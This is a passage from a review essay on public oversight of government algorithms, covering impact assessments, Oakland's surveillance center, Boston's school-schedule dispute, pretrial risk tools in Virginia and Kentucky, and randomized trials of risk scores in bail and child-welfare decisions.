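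These findings concern compliance and do not show whether assessments lead to better decisions. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and the State Department retired one. The rules may have stopped some bad systems, or the agencies may have dropped systems to avoid completing the requirements.

An act of the Connecticut General Assembly (2023) required a public inventory that records whether each state AI system had an impact assessment before use. The law firm Orrick's tracker still lists the act, as amended by a later bill. Canada requires assessments from federal departments, and the Netherlands has a tool for assessing effects on fundamental rights, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). The same index found that only 18 percent of countries require governments to disclose their AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026),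 a study of Canada's public AI register, cautions that how well assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how agencies carry them out.

An assessment can also come too late to affect whether a government uses a system at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticizes state officials for planning how to use AI before they have decided whether to use it.

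### Budget votes

City councils usually have to approve spending on large systems, which gives members and residents a chance to ask questions. Levy and colleagues use Oakland, California, to show that this check works only some of the time. In 2010 the city's police and fire departments got the council's approval for a Domain Awareness Center, which would combine video and sensor feeds to protect the port. Federal antiterrorism money paid for the project, which few people noticed.

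In 2013 the departments asked permission to accept a second federal grant for a much larger version. A local group, the Oakland Privacy Working Group, found that the purchase broke a city ban on contracts with companies involved in nuclear weapons work. Separately, a routine budget discussion revealed how large the program had become. Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance had recently made residents more suspicious. The council scaled back the center and created a citizen task force on surveillance technology, which later became permanent.

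The council had a vote on both occasions, so the vote alone does not explain the different results. Opponents in 2013 were well organized, could point to a breach of city rules and had unusually good timing. Outside grants weaken budget oversight because they cost the city little, and a free or very cheap tool may never come before the council. Some public comment periods are also too short or obscure to matter.

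### Lawsuits, moratoria and bans

People who lose their liberty, housing or benefits after an automated decision can argue in court that the government denied them due process, meaning fair procedures such as notice and a chance to respond. Levy and colleagues mention challenges to risk scores in sentencing and to automated decisions about public benefits. A court can compel answers that a vendor has refused to give a city. But a person usually has to be harmed first and then find a lawyer. The federal memorandum does little to change this because it creates no rights on which a person could base a claim.

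Local governments can also ban a technology, suspend it for a time or limit its use. San Francisco, Berkeley and Boston had adopted bans on face recognition by the time of the review. Other places had moratoria pending further study, or allowed the technology only for certain purposes, such as investigating violent felonies. A ban avoids the need to supervise each use, but it also rules out any legitimate uses. Levy and colleagues reported little empirical evidence on the long-term effects of any of these measures. Their list describes the situation in 2021 and doesn't show which bans are still in force.

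A city's ban on its own agencies also doesn't cover other users, such as federal agencies. Department of Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. FedScoop describes it as one of the department's most controversial high-impact uses. Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, classified its face matching for airline check-in as not high-impact. Das and colleagues quote its justification that the system is "an option for travelers, not a requirement".

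### Blaming the algorithm at Stanford

The review's example of officials blaming software for their own decisions is Stanford's vaccine plan of December 2020. Stanford's hospital is private, so the case illustrates this habit outside government.

Ross and Brodwin (2020) reported in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that only seven of 1,300 medical residents made the list for the first doses. The formula combined age, job characteristics and public health guidance. Experts they interviewed thought it prioritized preventing deaths over preventing infections, and estimated exposure from people's usual duties. A 68-year-old physician who was seeing patients by video could therefore rank above a young resident who met dozens of Covid-19 patients a day. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, pointed out that Stanford could have discovered this by asking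 staff to enter their details in advance. Karen Hao, a journalist who covered the case, told Marketplace that the formula was not very complex.

The institution blamed the algorithm, but it also issued a written apology accepting "complete responsibility for the errors in the execution of our vaccine distribution plan", as quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). The apology complicates the review's account, although the institution did not say in it who chose the factors or why. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, the hospital then let individual departments decide who went first. Today's rules would not require an impact assessment if a federal hospital used a formula of this kind, because people wrote every rule in it.

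### The Boston school schedule

In Boston, members of the public blamed the algorithm. In 2017, the school district held a contest, with $15,000 in prize money, for software to plan bus routes and school start times. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won, and their plan would have changed 84 percent of start times. Under the existing schedule, 39 percent of white students and smaller shares of other groups started at the desirable time, between 8 and 9 a.m. The plan would have raised this to about 54 percent of students in each major racial and ethnic group. But it would also have moved some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents carried signs that read "Families over algorithms". The district dropped the new start times, giving up as much as $15 million in annual savings.

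Goodman analyzed the dispute in a two-part essay in The Regulatory Review, *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* and *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). She calls it "algorithmic scapegoating" because opponents of a large and sudden change focused on the software that had calculated it. Mulligan also used the phrase in the title of a keynote, *Beyond Algorithmic Scapegoating* (2019).

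Good evidence supports Goodman's reading. The software optimized for the goals the district had set, and administrators had considered and rejected "minimizing overall change" as a goal. The researchers could have run the program again with more weight on stability. A committee that drew up the same schedule by hand would have sent the same children to school at 7:15. The district also kept the same project's changes to its bus routes, which eliminated close to 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. If people had objected mainly to planning by algorithm, the route changes should have drawn objections too.

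The term "scapegoating" also has problems. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, which represent people the plan was supposed to help, opposed the schedule because low-income families have less flexibility to adjust to new hours. Calling the opposition scapegoating makes it easy to overlook these groups and their objection to the policy itself. And the software did not take all the blame, as a scapegoat would. Protesters confronted the school committee, the dispute became a political crisis for the mayor, and the superintendent eventually resigned.

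The algorithm also mattered, because fast software made it practical to change nearly every school's start time at once. The district had last restructured start times in 1990, and planners working by hand could only do it piecemeal. The district had consulted about 10,000 people, but mostly about their general aims, and gave them no chance to try other settings or see how the changes would affect their own children. Goodman herself criticizes these omissions and notes that "the machine says so" can be used to rebuke someone who wants an explanation. Parents who complained about "the algorithm" may have been objecting to that kind of answer.

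Advocates of AI can also use the term against critics. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Regulators Should Support the Adoption of AI That Addresses Human Bias* (2023) cites Boston and says the algorithm "wasn't really the problem". The term describes the software fairly, but it is misleading if it implies that the protesters had no case against the schedule or how the district adopted it.

San Francisco later tried something closer to what Goodman recommends. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a program fast enough for policymakers to explore many schedules and compare their consequences. In 2021 the district changed the hours of all 133 of its schools, saving more than $5 million a year in transportation. This shows that a district can carry out a change of this size with an algorithm. It is weaker evidence that interaction with the program was why the change succeeded,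 because the two cities differed in other ways and policymakers rather than parents used the program.

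## Discretion and human oversight of individual decisions

Human oversight of an algorithm can mean case review, in which an official looks at the output for one person and may depart from it. It can also mean public oversight, in which councils, courts, auditors and residents examine a whole system and can change or end it. A rule that a person must make the final decision provides only case review. A call screener in Allegheny County, for example, can set aside one family's score but can't change the model that scores the next family. Elected officials can cancel the model, but they are unlikely to notice a mistake in one family's file.

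### Why officials keep their discretion

Officials used judgment in individual cases long before they had risk scores. To explain why, Levy and colleagues draw on Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which argued that frontline workers face situations too complicated to reduce to a program because their tasks "call for sensitive observation and judgement". For example, Wildeman and three co-authors transcribed a meeting in Douglas County, Colorado, about a report alleging physical abuse. The caseworkers couldn't tell whether some cuts came from abuse or from scratching, and a rule about injuries would not have settled the question.

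Levy, Chasalow and Riley conclude that this discretion can help or harm. A worker who knows something that isn't in the data can correct a bad score. But a worker can also treat people with similar scores differently. The review cites studies of criminal courts in which compliance with recommendations varied by defendants' age, race and income. Other workers defer to the output even when they are free to depart from it, a tendency known as automation bias.

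The review describes research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin on how some workers in police departments and criminal courts resist algorithms. Judges worried that administrators and defense attorneys would use risk assessments to compare their sentencing records, and thought the scores added nothing to their own expertise. Judges and police officers responded by ignoring recommendations and obscuring data. Some officers tampered with the antennas on their cars so that managers couldn't hear their conversations. More accurate predictions would not have changed their minds, because they objected to the surveillance.

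### What a high score means

A judge who sees only that a defendant scored 6 on a scale from 1 to 6 may greatly overestimate the risk that the defendant will miss court. In a validation study that Levy and colleagues cite, about 10 percent of defendants with a score of 1 missed court, compared with about 30 percent of those with a score of 6. That threefold difference is useful to know, but if a judge detained 100 people with the top score to prevent absences, about 70 of them would have come to court anyway.

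Showing the probability next to the score may not be enough to prevent this mistake. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a child-welfare tool in another Colorado county, with scores from 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years, and even a score of 20 meant only a 48 percent chance. The screen showed these percentages in a corner, but workers seem to have discussed only the scores. Wildeman and co-authors found the same in Douglas County, where one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant.

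### Mandates in Kentucky and California

States can also decide how much discretion counties and judges have. Kentucky told judges to consider risk assessments in pretrial decisions and used one tool statewide, so a defendant would get the same score in any county. But Levy and colleagues point out that age or criminal history may predict behavior better in some places than in others, so the same score could represent different levels of risk in different counties.

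California's SB 10 would have let each locality choose its own tool under the supervision of the state's Judicial Council, with both responsible for validating it. Levy and colleagues write that this created confusion and extra administrative work. The law never took effect because voters rejected it in a referendum in November 2020, almost a year before the review appeared, but Levy and colleagues don't mention this. Their source for the confusion dates from 2019, so it concerns the law's design rather than its operation.

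Kentucky's mandate moved discretion without eliminating it. Riley (2024) reports in *Overriding (In)justice* that state-run call centers calculate the scores, which leaves local officers little influence over them. But the state's supreme court also has pretrial officers write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug or alcohol use. By choosing which details to emphasize, an officer can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

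### How officers in Virginia get around a score

Riley, who co-wrote the review, interviewed 74 people for this later study and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the work was in Virginia, where pretrial agencies covering 115 of the state's 133 cities and counties use the same tool. An officer interviews the defendant in jail, enters the risk factors and gets a recommendation to release or detain. The recommendation goes to the judge in a report.

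Virginia allows officers to override a recommendation if they justify it in writing, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15 percent of recommendations. One officer overrode recommendations so often that the state asked about it. Officers can avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and adding remarks about mitigating or aggravating circumstances. In another place, which had no formal override policy, the head of pretrial services brought cake to judges' meetings and found a way to add her supervisors' written narratives to the case documents.

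Officers can also change the inputs. One input is whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 and excluded odd jobs. Another officer said of defendants on the edge between release and detention, "I will go back and play with it". The officer tries different answers on employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changes. Usually it doesn't, but in a few cases it has.

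People outside the agency can even affect whether a defendant gets a score. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined interviews, to avoid arranging them. A defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score, and a judge may interpret the missing score as a refusal to cooperate.

Officers sometimes override the tool because they disagree with its target variable. The tool defines danger as a new arrest or a missed court date, but several officers thought people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home. A more accurate prediction of the same target would not have satisfied them.

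Riley classifies overrides along four dimensions:

- formality: how far rules, policies or conventions govern the act;
- traceability: whether it leaves a record, and whether the record identifies the officer;
- observability: who can see it, such as a judge or the public;
- enforceability: whether it breaks an explicit rule.

A written override is recorded and goes to the judge. An officer who changes an answer about employment leaves no sign that the score might have been different, and may not be breaking a rule, because the state's criteria are loose. A state that counts only written overrides will therefore underestimate how often officers intervene. Lowering the cap on overrides may push officers toward methods that nobody can check. Riley's interviews show how officers do this, but not how often, or whether it increases or reduces detention overall.

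### Three randomized trials

Showing whether officials decide better with a score requires comparing their decisions with and without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Grimon and Mills studied how a Colorado county chooses which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied supervisors in Northampton County who decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny.

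| Trial | Cases | Who could see the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | 1,891 arrests | A judge | No significant change in the accuracy of bail decisions |
| Grimon and Mills | 4,681 children | Teams of about five workers | Index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment down 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046); injury admissions down 21% (p = 0.068) |
| Baron and colleagues | 4,752 referrals | Supervisors | More services and foster care for children at highest predicted risk; fewer later maltreatment referrals |

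In Dane County, the judge received a recommendation in a random half of cases from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when the judge did not see it and in 75.5 percent when the judge did. The share of defendants who got cash bail was almost the same in both groups, at about 25 and 26 percent.

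Measuring accuracy here is difficult because nobody can observe how a defendant with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomly choosing which cases come with recommendations solves part of the problem. In an invented example, a judge gives signature bonds to 700 of 1,000 defendants in each group, and 100 of them miss court in the group without recommendations, compared with 80 in the group with them. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released. With recommendations, the judge has therefore set cash bail for 20 more people who would have missed court and 20 fewer who would have appeared. That makes 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of mistakes in either group remains unknown. In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in mistakes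 for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. In the group without recommendations, cash bail would have risen from 25 to 36 percent of cases, and more of it would have been unnecessary. The results come from interim data, and Grimon and Mills note that the trial evaluated only one judge, so other judges might respond differently.

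Grimon and Mills ran their trial for 17 months from November 2020. Workers looked up the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could. Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. Grimon and Mills reported a 29 percent fall in an earlier abstract, but 21 percent in the 2026 version. The smaller estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, while the fall in the index, which combines six kinds of hospital visit, just meets it. That fall is about 11 percent of the gap between children whom the county removed to foster care and those it did not.

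These results are encouraging, but their strength depends on how the visits are combined. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the method of combining them, and a simple count gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). A real effect is supported by the fact that all six measures moved in the same direction. A technical problem also hid the scores of 11 percent of the children who should have had them, and those children's outcomes resembled the control group's, as they would if showing the scores made the difference.

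The evidence on race is weaker. Among children with below-median risk scores, the county was 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children when workers couldn't see the score, and the rates were similar when they could. But the whole sample included only 170 Black children. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but not by enough to rule out chance. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to an error in how a statistical command handled their data.

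Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. They also found fewer later referrals, but this may not mean less maltreatment, because referrals are an imperfect proxy for it, as they were in the first version of Allegheny County's tool. Foster care might also reduce referrals simply because the child no longer lives with the family. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in later referrals even though hospital visits fell, and they consider referrals a noisy measure of children's welfare.

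### Why courts and child protection might differ

The trials differ in too many ways to show that scores help caseworkers but not judges. One measured the accuracy of decisions, while the others measured what happened to children. Scores could also help a judge make fewer of the most harmful mistakes without improving the judge's overall accuracy.

There are plausible reasons for a real difference. The bail tool condenses a short criminal record that a judge can read, while the Colorado child-welfare tool condenses several hundred facts about a family's history that workers would otherwise have to look up in the few minutes they have. The workers also knew the current allegation, which the model did not use, so both they and the model contributed information. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to family structure and recent changes. They chose better which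 families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores.

The county also investigates only about 30 percent of reports, so prioritizing them better helps even if the total stays the same, whereas a judge who sets bail has no such quota. Wildeman and co-authors add that judges have more status and protection than most public servants, while caseworkers tend to follow structured procedures and may face review by a supervisor.

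Caseworkers in Douglas County also decided in teams and used a tool from the same developers, but the score rarely changed their decisions. Wildeman and co-authors studied transcripts covering 207 referrals, some with access to the score and some without, and found only two decisions that changed because of it. One was the case of the unexplained cuts, which the team had planned to close until it saw a score of 16. Otherwise, caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment, ignored those in the middle and found reasons to dismiss the rest, for example by saying that the model relied too much on the past. A wider trial in the same county, which Covid-19 disrupted, was too small to detect effects on children.

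The timing of the score may explain part of the contrast. Douglas County's teams looked at it after they had discussed the case and reached a view. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams saw it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. People may find it easier to use a number while they are still deciding than to reverse a decision because of it. No trial has tested this by varying the order within one agency.

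### Can officials do what oversight policies ask?

Ben Green, who helped build the Memphis housing model, argues that case review cannot provide the protection governments expect from it. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. The policies depend on officials to recognize and correct bad output, but in Green's view the evidence suggests that people are unable to do this. As a result, the policies legitimize flawed systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that an agency should first show with evidence that a tool is appropriate and that the planned human review works, and then seek public approval.

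Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) provide the clearest evidence that people can catch errors. A technical fault made Allegheny County's screening tool display some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the family, so a wrong score could look out of place. A flaw that affects every score is harder to notice. If a model overstates risk for poor families in general, no single score looks odd to a caseworker who handles one family at a time.

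Automation bias also seems less common in courts than critics feared. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice, most of it American. They found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely too much on the tools. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the recommendations' influence declined over time. Their review is not systematic, and they call for more research on how overrides change over the years.

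But a judge who ignores a tool isn't necessarily overseeing it well. In the Virginia study, departures from the recommendations meant longer sentences for Black defendants. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, only some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. The judges who did better paid attention to aggravating circumstances, while the less accurate ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address did little to predict misconduct. Green's first claim is too sweeping because some officials do catch errors, but a policy that relies on every official to do so has little support.

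The trials are weaker evidence about oversight than they seem, because they compare officials who have a score with officials who don't. A test of oversight would compare officials who have a score with a tool that decides alone, and neither Ben-Michael and colleagues nor Grimon and Mills could run one. Both studies estimated that comparison indirectly and found that people using the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone. In Dane County, the judge's independence protected defendants from unnecessary bail. This supports keeping the judge but not the tool, because the judge was just as accurate without it.

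None of the trials tests Green's second claim, that human review legitimizes flawed systems. Riley's interviews offer some support for the part about responsibility. One Virginia agency was tired of prosecutors blaming its staff for recommendations, so it added a disclaimer to every report saying that the tool had generated the recommendations automatically. An officer said that fear of blame was the reason for recommending against bond for people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended: "let the judge override me".
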